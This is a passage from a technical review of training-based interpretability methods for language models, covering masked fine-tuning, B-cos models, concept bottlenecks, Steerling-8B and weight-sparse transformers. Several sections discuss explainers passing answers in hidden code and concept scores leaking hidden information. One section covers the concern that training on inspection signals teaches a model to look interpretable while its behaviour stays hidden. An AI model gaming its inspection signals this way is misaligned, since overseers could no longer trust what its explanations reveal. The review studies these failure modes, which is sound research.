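Signed input×gradient did worse than random on all three datasets, even though it was applied to the same fine-tuned model as the other methods. Masked fine-tuning therefore lets a developer measure faithfulness and reject bad explanations, but it doesn't ensure that any given explanation is faithful. Madsen and colleagues say that such a model doesn't guarantee that a faithful explanation exists.

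The ranking is less informative than it looks because some methods have an advantage on this test. Signed methods can mask all the words that support the correct label and leave only those that oppose it, which can push accuracy below chance. Beam search has an even bigger advantage because it searches for the masking order that hurts the model most, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. Its high score therefore mainly shows that the search works. Leave-one-out computes its scores in the same way as the test, as LIME did in *ERASER*, and it keeps that advantage even when masks are familiar to the model.

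Beam search also takes a lot of computation. With ten candidates, a text of 50 tokens can require up to about 25,000 runs of the model, and Madsen and colleagues didn't try it on long texts such as full film reviews. It isn't guaranteed to find the best order, and leave-one-out beat it on the yes-or-no questions.

Madsen and colleagues also claim that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful. This is plausible for leave-one-out, which depends on masks. For gradients, the evidence is a comparison with their earlier test, which used retraining. On film-review sentences, plain gradients achieved 40% of the theoretical best score for an unsigned method, compared with 26% in the earlier test. But the two tests used different models, and retraining can leak the correct label. The team couldn't run the new test on an ordinary fine-tuned model, because the masks would make the result invalid.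 The higher score could therefore come from better explanations, a better test or both.

### Masks in models that generate text

Madsen and colleagues leave generative models for future work. They suggest masking random words in the prompt while training the model to write the same continuation as before. Another idea, which needs no training, is to tell a chatbot that a marker in the text stands for redacted words, but one would have to check that the chatbot treats the marker that way.

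In 2021, Vafa and colleagues similarly fine-tuned next-word models on texts with randomly missing words, so that they could search for a small set of earlier words that would lead the model to predict the same next word as the full text. Steerling-8B, which generates text, was also trained on text with blanks. Neither case shows that a large finished chatbot can be trained this way without getting worse. A chatbot has to learn probabilities for its whole vocabulary at every position, not just the few label probabilities that a classifier learns for each set of visible words.

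### B-cos language models

B-cos conversion changes the network so that its own computation produces the attributions, whereas masked fine-tuning relies on a separate method to produce them. Böhle and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2022, and *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models.

An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its input $x$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, called a bias. A B-cos unit computes

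$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 if the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. When $B = 1$, the second factor disappears and the unit is linear. A larger $B$ reduces the output for inputs that match the weights poorly. For an input of length 10 and $B = 1.5$, a cosine of 0.9 gives 8.5 instead of 9, while a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.9 instead of 2. To get a strong output, training has to align the weights with patterns in the input that help with the task. Wang and colleagues call this alignment pressure.

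For any one input, the cosine factor is just a number, so the unit multiplies $x$ by a fixed list of weights. A different input gets a different list. The other parts of a transformer work the same way once the biases are gone. Attention, for example, takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the text. If $A_l$ is what enters layer $l$, and $A_1 = X$ is the list of token embeddings, the whole network is a product of matrices:

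$$f(X) = W_L(A_L) \cdots W_2(A_2)\, W_1(A_1)\, X = W(X)\, X.$$

A single logit is then a sum with one term per token,

$$\ell = \sum_i w_i(X) \cdot x_i,$$

and the term for token $i$ is its attribution. The terms add up exactly to the logit. In an ordinary network, the biases would leave over an amount that belongs to no token.

The scores do well on nativeness because they describe quantities in the network's own calculation. Their sum is exact, but they don't necessarily predict the effect of deleting a word, because $w_i(X)$ depends on the whole text and changes when a word is removed. In the earlier "not bad" classifier, if "not" works by changing the weight on "bad", the scores are −1 for "not" and 2 for "bad", as with relevance propagation when the rule holds the attention weight constant. If "bad" changes the weight on "not", the scores are 3 for "not" and −2 for "bad". Deleting either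 word lowers the logit, so in both cases someone using the scores to predict deletions would wrongly expect the logit to rise when the word with the negative score is deleted.

Wang and colleagues saw this in practice. A phrase such as "not good" usually got a sensible total score, but the score for "good" within it was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, even when the overall sentiment was the same. They note that other methods have a similar problem.

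### Converting a pretrained model

To convert a model such as BERT, an older language model still common in classification, Wang and colleagues:

1. remove all the biases, including those in the attention and normalisation layers;
2. remove the activation function just before the final classifier, because it can make the attributions numerically unstable;
3. replace the linear layers with B-cos layers, which start from the original weights;
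4. fine-tune the model on the task, using binary cross-entropy, a loss that judges the logit of each class separately.

Conversion takes little extra time because it happens during fine-tuning. On long film reviews, the converted BERT reached its best validation result after about 4,300 training steps, compared with 6,700 for an ordinary BERT, but its accuracy was lower, at 91.0% compared with 94.1%. An extra 20 rounds of pretraining on Wikipedia sentences raised its accuracy to 92.9% but brought the total to about 37,000 steps. A converted model with random starting weights reached only 88.3%, so the conversion depends on what the model learned in its original pretraining.

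Wang and colleagues report a loss of about one percentage point on the other two datasets, one of news topics and one of hate speech, though the loss on hate speech is 2.1 points in another of their comparisons. The loss grows with more alignment pressure. On hate speech, accuracy fell from 79.2% at $B = 1.25$ to 73.6% at $B = 2.5$. The main experiments used $B = 1.25$ or $1.5$.

Once the model is ready, computing an explanation takes 0.08 seconds per film review, compared with 6.8 seconds for LIME and 37 seconds for sampled Shapley values.

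### Are B-cos explanations more faithful?

Wang and colleagues compared B-cos attributions with post hoc attributions of ordinary models. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency in percentage points, averaged over different numbers of words. They also built a test without masks, which joins two texts from different classes, such as a sports story and a science story, and measures how much of the positive attribution for each class falls in that class's text. Attributions that don't depend on the class score 50%. The table gives the results for BERT with the two strongest post hoc methods, including DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the layers.

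| Dataset | Model and method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Joined texts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Ordinary, Shapley sampling | 44.0 | 0.5 | 82.9 |
| News topics | Ordinary, DecompX | 52.2 | 0.9 | 84.5 |
| News topics | B-cos | 64.2 | −1.3 | 87.9 |
| Film reviews | Ordinary, Shapley sampling | 58.3 | 2.4 | 71.3 |
| Film reviews | Ordinary, DecompX | 57.9 | 2.4 | 63.3 |
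| Film reviews | B-cos | 74.2 | −2.9 | 70.4 |
| Hate speech | Ordinary, Shapley sampling | 44.9 | 2.4 | 67.2 |
| Hate speech | Ordinary, DecompX | 44.9 | 2.7 | 66.8 |
| Hate speech | B-cos | 59.7 | −4.9 | 77.6 |

The negative numbers mean the model was more confident when it saw only the top-ranked words than when it saw the whole text. B-cos did best everywhere except on joined film reviews. Wang and colleagues call its explanations consistently more faithful, which is a little too strong, since on RoBERTa, DecompX beat it on joined news stories by 90.4 to 86.6.

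A more serious difficulty is that the comparison changes both the model and the method. If a model relies on only a few words, its confidence will fall a lot when they disappear, whichever method finds them. On hate speech, the comprehensiveness of input×gradient was 19.2 on the ordinary BERT and 44.9 on the converted one, so a large part of an improvement can come from the model. The fairest evidence for B-cos is the comparison on the converted model, where B-cos attributions scored 59.7 and input×gradient scored 44.9. Input×gradient is a weak baseline, though, and running Shapley sampling on the converted model as well would be more informative. The masks are also a problem because the fine-tuning in these experiments didn't include any. A developer could try combining B-cos conversion with masked fine-tuning.

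Wang and colleagues also asked five people to rate explanations of 100 short texts from 1 to 5. The raters found B-cos explanations easier to understand than those of three post hoc methods, and closer to how a person would reason. Both differences were statistically significant. However, the ratings measure plausibility, and alignment pressure makes explanations sparser, so the raters may simply have found them tidier.

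Conversion can also change what the model relies on. People had labelled 49% of the test texts containing the word "black" as toxic. The ordinary BERT classified 53% of these texts as toxic, and the converted model classified 57% as toxic at $B = 1.5$ and 74% at $B = 2.5$. In one text labelled non-toxic, replacing "blacks" with "whites" cut the converted model's confidence in "toxic" from 93% to 9% at $B = 1.5$. Clearer explanations may help a developer notice such a bias, but they would be a poor guide to how biased the original model was.

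The evidence for models that generate text is thinner. Wang and colleagues converted GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, using a mild $B$ of 1.1 and further training on 500,000 and 4 million sentences. GPT-2 became slightly better at predicting text and Llama slightly worse. The B-cos attributions did better than the alternatives on grammar tests, such as whether the attribution for "herself" in "Katherine can't help herself" ranked "Katherine" highly. But a high score shows faithfulness only if the model chooses "herself" because of "Katherine", and the tests don't check that.

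### Models that select words and then predict

Another approach is to train an explainer, which selects a few words, together with a predictor that sees only those words. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises long selections. As Jethani and colleagues showed in 2021, the explainer can still pass on the answer in code, like the comma and the full stop in the earlier example. Choosing one of the 179 tokens in an average film review can convey $\log_2 179 \approx 7.5$ bits, and the verdict takes only one bit. The penalty on long selections even encourages this, because a code needs just one word while real evidence may be spread over five.

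Jethani and colleagues also describe a problem that can occur without any code. Suppose a medical file covers two patients and its first line identifies which one the question is about. The explainer uses that line to find the right patient and selects "fever". Given "fever", the predictor produces the right diagnosis. The explanation omits the first line, although changing it would change the answer.

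To prevent the code, they train the predictor first, on random selections of words. If commas are equally common in positive and negative reviews, a predictor given only a comma learns to output 50%. The explainer is trained afterwards with the predictor fixed, so selecting the comma doesn't improve its results. A similar network can independently evaluate other explainers. If the original predictor can predict the label from the selected words but the evaluator can't, the original explainer and predictor are probably using a code. The evaluator's training is much like masked fine-tuning, so a model fine-tuned that way could be used as the evaluator.

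This doesn't make the explainer transparent. If a review praises the cast and condemns the script, the explainer may select only the word "terrible", and the selection doesn't show how it weighed the praise. Wang and colleagues similarly object that both halves of such a system are still opaque neural networks. In their hate speech tests, a select-then-predict model trained partly on words that people had marked was slightly more accurate than the B-cos model (80.1% against 78.6%), but its comprehensiveness was much lower (36.1 against 59.7). As before, the numbers come from two different models.

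Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proposed a different repair in 2023, which starts from a finished model and needs no explainer network. They reason that attributions often fail because the model reacts when irrelevant parts of the input are removed, so they train a copy of the model not to react. The method looks for the parts of each input that matter and tunes the copy so that erasing everything else hardly changes its prediction. A second requirement keeps the copy's predictions close to the original's. They tested the method on images. Since the tuning adjusts the copy and the selections together, it would be prudent to check the selections with an independent judge. The rule about copies also applies, since the second requirement covers only whole inputs.

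### The loss of the final classifier

Attribution quality can depend on training even when nobody trained the model for explanation. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained image networks and trained only a new final classifier, which made up less than 10% of the parameters. They compared binary cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Attributions for the classifiers trained with binary cross-entropy marked the right object in a picture better and did better in pixel-deletion tests. They found the same pattern for many attribution methods and several kinds of pretraining, and found that the classifier's training mattered much more than how the rest of the network had been trained.

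They think the reason is that ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount $\delta$ to every logit changes no probability:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_c + \delta}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k + \delta}} = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}.$$

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a lion next to a tree. The table shows how much the mane and the tree contribute to each logit under two possible final classifiers.

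| Classifier | Mane to "lion" | Tree to "lion" | Logit of "lion" | Mane to "zebra" | Tree to "zebra" | Logit of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

Classifiers A and B both give "lion" a probability of 88%, but an attribution of the "lion" logit highlights the mane in A and mostly the tree in B. Ordinary cross-entropy is the same for both, so training with it doesn't favour either. Binary cross-entropy is lower for A because it penalises B for giving the wrong answer, "zebra", a logit of 3. In a real example with two equivalent classifiers, Gairola and colleagues found that 65.7% of the positive attribution fell on the correct picture in a grid for one classifier and 11.9% for the other.

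The attribution for B is correct, since the tree adds 4 to that classifier's "lion" logit. But the tree also adds 5 to the "zebra" logit, so it is a mistake to read its contribution to the "lion" logit alone as a reason for choosing "lion" over "zebra".

These results show that, for images, the quality of post hoc explanations depends on how the model was trained, though people often assume it doesn't because the methods can be run on any model. For text, the evidence is limited and mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained a B-cos model on hate speech with ordinary instead of binary cross-entropy, comprehensiveness fell from 59.7 to 49.2, but the results for sufficiency and joined texts improved slightly.

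The logits of language models trained with ordinary cross-entropy are also ambiguous. Someone who can't change the loss can avoid this ambiguity by attributing the difference between two logits. In the example, the mane contributes 3 to the difference between "lion" and "zebra" and the tree contributes −1, whichever classifier the network has.

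## What do models built around concepts or sparse circuits guarantee?

Fine-tuning starts from whatever a model learned in pretraining. A developer who trains a model from scratch can decide in advance that it will compute its output from named concepts, or through few enough connections for people to trace.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck for classifiers in 2020. One network turns the input into scores for named concepts, and a second, simpler one predicts the answer from those scores alone. A film-review classifier might give "praises the acting" a score of 0.9 and "criticises the plot" a score of 0.2, and compute the sentiment logit as $3 \times 0.9 - 2 \times 0.2 = 2.3$. Someone who sees that the review never criticises the plot can set the second score to zero, and the logit rises by exactly 0.4.

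The main weakness of the design is leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose a model that ranks job applicants scores "plays a sport" at 0.90 for men who play one and 0.95 for women who do. A reader would take both scores as a yes. But if the second network multiplies the score by 100, the difference moves the logit by 5, and the ranking depends on gender. The attribution still predicts what happens when someone changes the score, so it meets the agreement condition, but it fails the interpretation condition.

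Leakage tends to appear when developers train both networks together, because any extra information in the scores improves the predictions. Koh and colleagues also tried training the second network on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use small differences between scores. Developers can also round every score to 0 or 1. That removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.95, but the scores for 20 concepts can still carry 20 bits of information, and one bit is enough to encode gender.

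Strict bottlenecks also lose accuracy when the named concepts omit something the task needs. Hybrid designs therefore add a side channel that isn't tied to named concepts. Gao and colleagues describe one such design for language models, CB-LLM (Sun and colleagues, 2025). It trains an adversary to predict the concepts from the side channel, and trains the channel to make those predictions fail. This discourages the channel from duplicating the concepts, but it doesn't limit how much the output depends on other information in the channel.

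Backpack models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, don't need labels. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed lists of numbers, called sense vectors, which tend to capture different meanings or uses of the word. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text, so each sense's contribution to each logit can be calculated exactly. People have to work out what a sense means from the words it makes more likely. An ordinary transformer computes the weights, so readers can see how much weight a sense of "bank" received but not why it received that weight.

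### How Steerling-8B splits a logit

Steerling-8B is a much larger hybrid bottleneck model. Its developer, Guide Labs, made the measurements below and reported them in a paper by Madsen and colleagues and in company posts. Guide Labs has published the base model's weights and some code, so outsiders could repeat many of the measurements.

The model writes by filling in blanks, a method called masked diffusion. In training, it learned to predict the original tokens after a random share of them had been replaced with a mask token. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position it is most confident about, and repeats this until the block is complete.

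Just before the last layer, a concept module rewrites the hidden state $h$ as

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i.$$

Here $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model detects known concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a list of numbers that the model learned for that concept. There are 33,732 known concepts, all with labels. The term $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which had no labels in training, and $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$ is the residual. The last layer only multiplies by $W_y$, so

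$$\ell_y = \ell_{\text{known}} + \ell_{\text{unknown}} + \ell_{\text{residual}},$$

where each part is the product of $W_y$ with the matching term, such as $\ell_{\text{known}} = \hat{k}^\top W_y$.

If "wildlife" has an activation of 0.8 and $K_i^\top W_y$ is 5 for "lion", the concept contributes 4 to the logit for "lion". The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so each logit has at most 160 concept terms plus a residual.

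### Labels and losses

The labels come from Atlas, an automatic pipeline. A language model from Mistral tagged 44 million passages. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. The Mistral model then named the remaining clusters, and Guide Labs trained a smaller model to label the whole corpus of about 11 billion passages.

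These labels are noisy. The same Mistral model that generated the original tags also scored how well the labels fit held-out passages. Its scores averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. People who rated small samples from earlier stages of the pipeline gave scores about 0.4 higher than the model's.

Training combined four losses. The language-modelling loss rewards correct predictions of the masked tokens. The concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels, which state that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. If $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$, the model's probability that the concept occurs at least once is

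$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}),$$

where the product covers the passage's masked tokens. Three tokens with activations of 0.5 give 0.875. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever the correct known concepts leave out of $h$. The independence loss penalises covariance between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat the known ones. Zero covariance is a limited guarantee, since $x$ and $x^2$ have none when $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, although the first determines the second.

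To prevent leakage, Guide Labs at first fed the true labels into the sum instead of the predicted activations. By the end of pretraining, it used the true labels half the time. It phased them out during mid-training, a shorter second stage, because labels aren't available when the model is in use. The language-modelling loss could then shape the activations again, and only the concept loss kept them close to their labels.

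### What the exact sum guarantees

The split looks like a bottleneck, but substituting the definition of the residual gives

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h.$$

When nobody edits anything, the last layer therefore receives the same hidden state as it would without the concept module. The sum would be equally exact with random concepts, because the residual would make up the difference, as the error terms do in circuit tracing.

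Edits to the sum do have exactly predictable effects. If a user lowers the activation of "wildlife" from 0.8 to 0.3 and keeps all the other terms fixed, including the residual, the logit for "lion" falls by 2.5. If the software recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would absorb the change and the logit would stay the same.

A better test of whether the concepts matter is to remove the residual. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), the post that announced the model, reports that this has only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. Guide Labs had randomly dropped part of the residual during training to make the model rely on it less. An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual in its formula. Madsen and colleagues compared small models with and without a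 residual, and kept it because leaving it out reduced capability too much.

The network that sets the activations is still opaque. The sum can show that "wildlife" added 4 to a logit, but the concept's activation of 0.8 comes from a transformer with billions of weights. Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients to estimate which prompt tokens raised a concept's activation, and this step therefore relies on the same kind of approximation used for a frozen model.

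The model also uses one set of weights to detect a concept such as "wildlife" and another, $K_i$, to add it to the sum. The label supervises detection directly, but the effect of $K_i$ on the output depends on the rest of training. A concept could therefore be active in the right passages and still make words more likely that have little to do with its name.

The concept module learns a separate direction for each concept, so no one has to find directions after training. Madsen and colleagues write that this sidesteps superposition, but the module puts 134,928 directions into a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, so they still overlap. The overlap is greatest for the unknown concepts, which Guide Labs compressed into a 256-dimensional subspace to save memory. Many combinations of unknown concepts could give the same $\hat{u}$, so the combination in an explanation depends partly on how the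 module learned to divide $\hat{u}$ up.

### What the score of 0.876 measures

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues compute

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\ell_{\text{known}}| + |\ell_{\text{unknown}}|}{|\ell_{\text{known}}| + |\ell_{\text{unknown}}| + |\ell_{\text{residual}}|}$$

and average it over held-out predictions. The base model scores 0.876, and the version trained to follow instructions scores 0.893.

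The 88% score combines known and unknown concepts, so the named concepts may explain less than 88% of the output. For example, a prediction with contributions of 0 from the known concepts, 9 from the unknown ones and 1 from the residual would score 0.9. Anyone who wants names for the unknown concepts has to add them after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Because the score uses absolute values, it also doesn't show when contributions cancel. Suppose the known concepts contribute +5, the unknown ones −4 and the residual +1. The score is again $9/10$, but the logit is only 2, and the residual accounts for half of that.

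The score can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. As with the lion and the zebra, adding the same list of numbers to every row of $W$ leaves every probability unchanged. For a single prediction, such a change could turn contributions of +5, −4 and +1 into +1, 0 and +1, which lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5 while the logit remains 2. Reporting contributions to the difference between two candidate tokens' logits would remove this ambiguity. Separate figures for the known and unknown concepts would show how much of that difference comes from labelled concepts.

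### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs ran a study to check that the names in its library mean something to people. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label, ranked by

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

A word that makes up 2% of the words in those passages and 0.1% of the words overall has a lift of 20. Nine people who saw only the lists named each one and rated how clearly it formed a concept. They gave 55% of their ratings to the two clearest levels and 17% to the two least clear.

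Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of these concepts without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from the same branch of the subject classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did well, partly because the Mistral model that wrote them received 50 to 100 tags for each cluster, while the people received only a list of words. The study supports the claim that most names describe the passages they label, but it didn't involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show whether that model's own variable for "sports" also carries information about gender.

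Madsen and colleagues check the model itself in two ways. In the first, a judge model rates how well the tokens that each known concept favours most match the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This tests the words that a concept promotes, but it would miss leakage through small differences in the activation.

The second check is the concept loss on held-out text, which was 0.002. This low loss means little, because nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage. The pipeline assigned about eight of the 33,732 labels to each passage in its own held-out test. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

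A more useful figure from Guide Labs is that in 96.2% of comparisons, the model gives a higher score where a concept is present than where one is absent. Even so, if the comparisons are between concepts in the same passage, about 1,280 absent concepts would on average outscore each present one, though a few badly ranked concepts could account for much of that. A more direct test of leakage would measure how much the scores for concepts unrelated to gender differ between paired texts that are identical except for an applicant's gender.

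### The trained mask

Steerling-8B has an advantage over most frozen models in input attribution, because its training included masks at every position and at many rates. When Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, it masked tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answers, so a prompt with one masked word resembles the training data. Masking a word and running the model again therefore meets the validity condition.

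However, Guide Labs computes its input attributions with integrated gradients, which move each token's embedding gradually from the mask to the real word. Madsen and colleagues report that each token was either entirely masked or entirely present during training. The model was therefore trained only on the two ends of this path, which contradicts their claim that the path consists of states the model was trained on.

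The scores may still be accurate, but the training doesn't guarantee it. The paper defines a token's attribution as the effect of masking it, and integrated gradients can give a different number, as they did for "bad" in "not bad". A user can check the scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens one at a time and comparing the effects. For a short prompt, masking every token in turn is simpler and doesn't require gradients.

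### Similar training texts

To find similar training texts, Guide Labs divides an answer into passages and averages the hidden states in each. A small network then reduces each average from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, and the software searches an index of about 11 billion training passages for the closest matches. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the matches show resemblance, not causal influence.

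The search doesn't fully meet even the paper's more modest requirement, that the similarity scores come from the model's own representation. A different model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, computed the index. The small network learned to convert Steerling-8B's hidden states into the embeddings this other model would produce for the same text. If the conversion were perfect, a user could paste the answer into the embedding model and get the same results without Steerling-8B. The results would then show which training texts resemble the answer, but nothing specific to Steerling-8B.

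Guide Labs reports that the index finds the right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. The test queries were passages from the index itself, so the figure shows that compressing the index did little harm. It doesn't measure whether the results for a new answer are useful.

PRISM, a design Ley and colleagues published in 2026, builds the link to training data into its computation. It forms each prediction from a mixture of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. According to Madsen and colleagues, it has so far worked at a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B.

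### What went wrong in training

Madsen and colleagues report problems that appeared during pretraining. They raised the average share of masked tokens from 20% to 80% over the run because this schedule had done slightly better in a small experiment. In the full run, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle and then fell by about a quarter. By then, most of the text in each example was masked. The known and unknown concepts also began to overlap late in the run. Mathematics and code made up only about 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens, and the model did badly at both.

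The most revealing failure was in steering, where a user pushes the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction $K_c$ to the hidden states in several layers. For about a third of the less common concepts, adding the direction at any strength failed to activate the concept's own detector. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model was never trained with such additions. Detecting a concept and adding it also use separate weights, which probably contributed because nothing had required the two sets to match.

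They therefore added short phases of steering practice to mid-training. A judge model scored the steered texts on how strongly they expressed the concept and how well they read, and the combined score, out of 2, rose from 1.020 to 1.148. Before mid-training, asking for the concept in a prompt had already scored 1.156.

This is a harder test than editing the final sum, because the added direction passes through the transformer's nonlinear layers. The exact formula for the last layer doesn't predict the direction's effect in those layers, so the steering scores are evidence about control, not agreement.

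Mid-training also repaired some of the other damage. MMLU rose by 17 percentage points, and the overlap between known and unknown concepts fell by 19%. But after the final training on instructions, the overlap measure rose from 1.546 to 2.863, worse than at the end of pretraining.

### Can training on explanations make them misleading?

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's activations to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals used to inspect it. Such training could teach a model to produce reassuring signals without changing the behaviour they were supposed to reveal.

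The architecture avoids part of the objection because a known concept's contribution is a term in the final sum, so changing it changes the logit as long as the residual stays fixed. Removing the residual also has little effect, which suggests that the known and unknown concepts together carry most of the information needed for the benchmarks.

The architecture doesn't ensure that predictions depend mainly on the labelled concepts. A model could learn to activate "medicine" whenever a text is about medicine, because the concept loss rewards that, while its recommendations depend on the unknown concepts. A user would see "medicine" high in the list and learn almost nothing about why the model made a recommendation. An outsider could test for this by removing both the unknown concepts and the residual and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

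Another useful test would be to train a small model on shuffled labels, so that "medicine" is attached to random passages. If that model got a similar score for concept contribution, the score couldn't be used to tell whether the labels are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared sparse autoencoders with partly random ones.

### Scaling and benchmarks

To estimate how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without it, using both ordinary next-token models and diffusion models from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed shift in how performance grows with compute, and that the performance loss doesn't increase with scale.

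The data fit that conclusion only loosely. For diffusion models, the fitted loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Taken literally, these fits mean that models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues more plausibly attribute the difference to the library's fixed size, which hurts the smallest models most. The library makes up 89% of all parameters at the 10-million size and 4% in Steerling-8B. The small models with concepts therefore start out unusually weak, which steepens the curve and makes it hard to tell how much the module hurts a large model.

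The listed compute budgets for models with concepts also span only a factor of 31, although the paper describes a range of three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Extrapolated that far, the best-fitting curve predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a good prediction of the total loss with the concept module, but the curve does not predict how much of that loss the module causes.

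Four measures of interpretability also improved with compute. However, the overlap between known and unknown concepts in Steerling-8B was 1.55, which is better than one fitted curve predicted and worse than another. The curve that used compute alone predicted 2.16, and the curve that used model size and data separately predicted 0.62.

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, most of them trained with considerably more compute. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

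| Model | Base model, average score | Instruction-trained, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's average score is about 11% below its peers' average, close to the roughly 10% gap that Guide Labs advertises. After instruction training, the gap is 26%. Most of the peers' scores come from their own developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ. All the peers are also well behind today's best models.

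LLaDA is probably the most informative comparison because, like Steerling-8B, it is a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Its base model scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B on average, mostly because of knowledge and mathematics, though Steerling-8B does better on two tests of everyday reasoning and science. Differences in data and compute could explain all of this. Measuring the concept module's effect fairly would require a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module.

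The number of parameters needed also depends on how many concepts the library holds. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions. In the current design, each known concept takes two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would need 8.2 billion parameters, as many as all of Steerling-8B. Compressing the lists, as Guide Labs did for the unknown concepts, would remove most of those parameters, but the concepts' directions would overlap more.

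### Weight-sparse transformers

Concept models have named variables near the output, but the computation before them remains opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make that computation readable. They trained small transformers on Python code, without concept labels, and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

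The team then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An algorithm removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the average task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. It removed a part by fixing that part's activation at its average value. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in dense models, which had a similar pretraining loss but no such limit on their weights.

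In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the full model failed when the team removed the circuit.

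Testing a circuit both alone and by removing it from the full model partly answers the objection by Méloux and colleagues, who found many circuits that could each do a task alone. If removing one circuit breaks the full model, the model depends on at least some of that circuit. But testing the circuit alone means fixing nearly every other activation at its average. This puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the test may not meet the validity condition.

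Correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence. An explanation that correctly predicts a mistake is more convincing than one that only accounts for correct answers. For a task that involves counting nested brackets, the team found that the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over the text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model misjudge the depth, which is what happened.

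Sparse training leaves a model with few connections, but it guarantees less about what they mean than the word "interpretable" may suggest. Researchers still have to find a circuit for each task and work out what its parts do. The finished circuits explain narrow choices between two tokens, and nobody has shown that a paragraph of advice could be explained the same way.

The OpenAI team estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same capability. Making the weights sparser made the circuits smaller but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

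One way to avoid that problem is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. The team trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, between the two models' activations at each layer. The training aimed for good predictions even when a computation started in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other. The team could then change a readable part of the sparse model, such as the signal for the type of quotation mark, and carry the change over to the dense model, whose output moved in the expected direction. They describe these results as preliminary, and the rule about copies applies here too.

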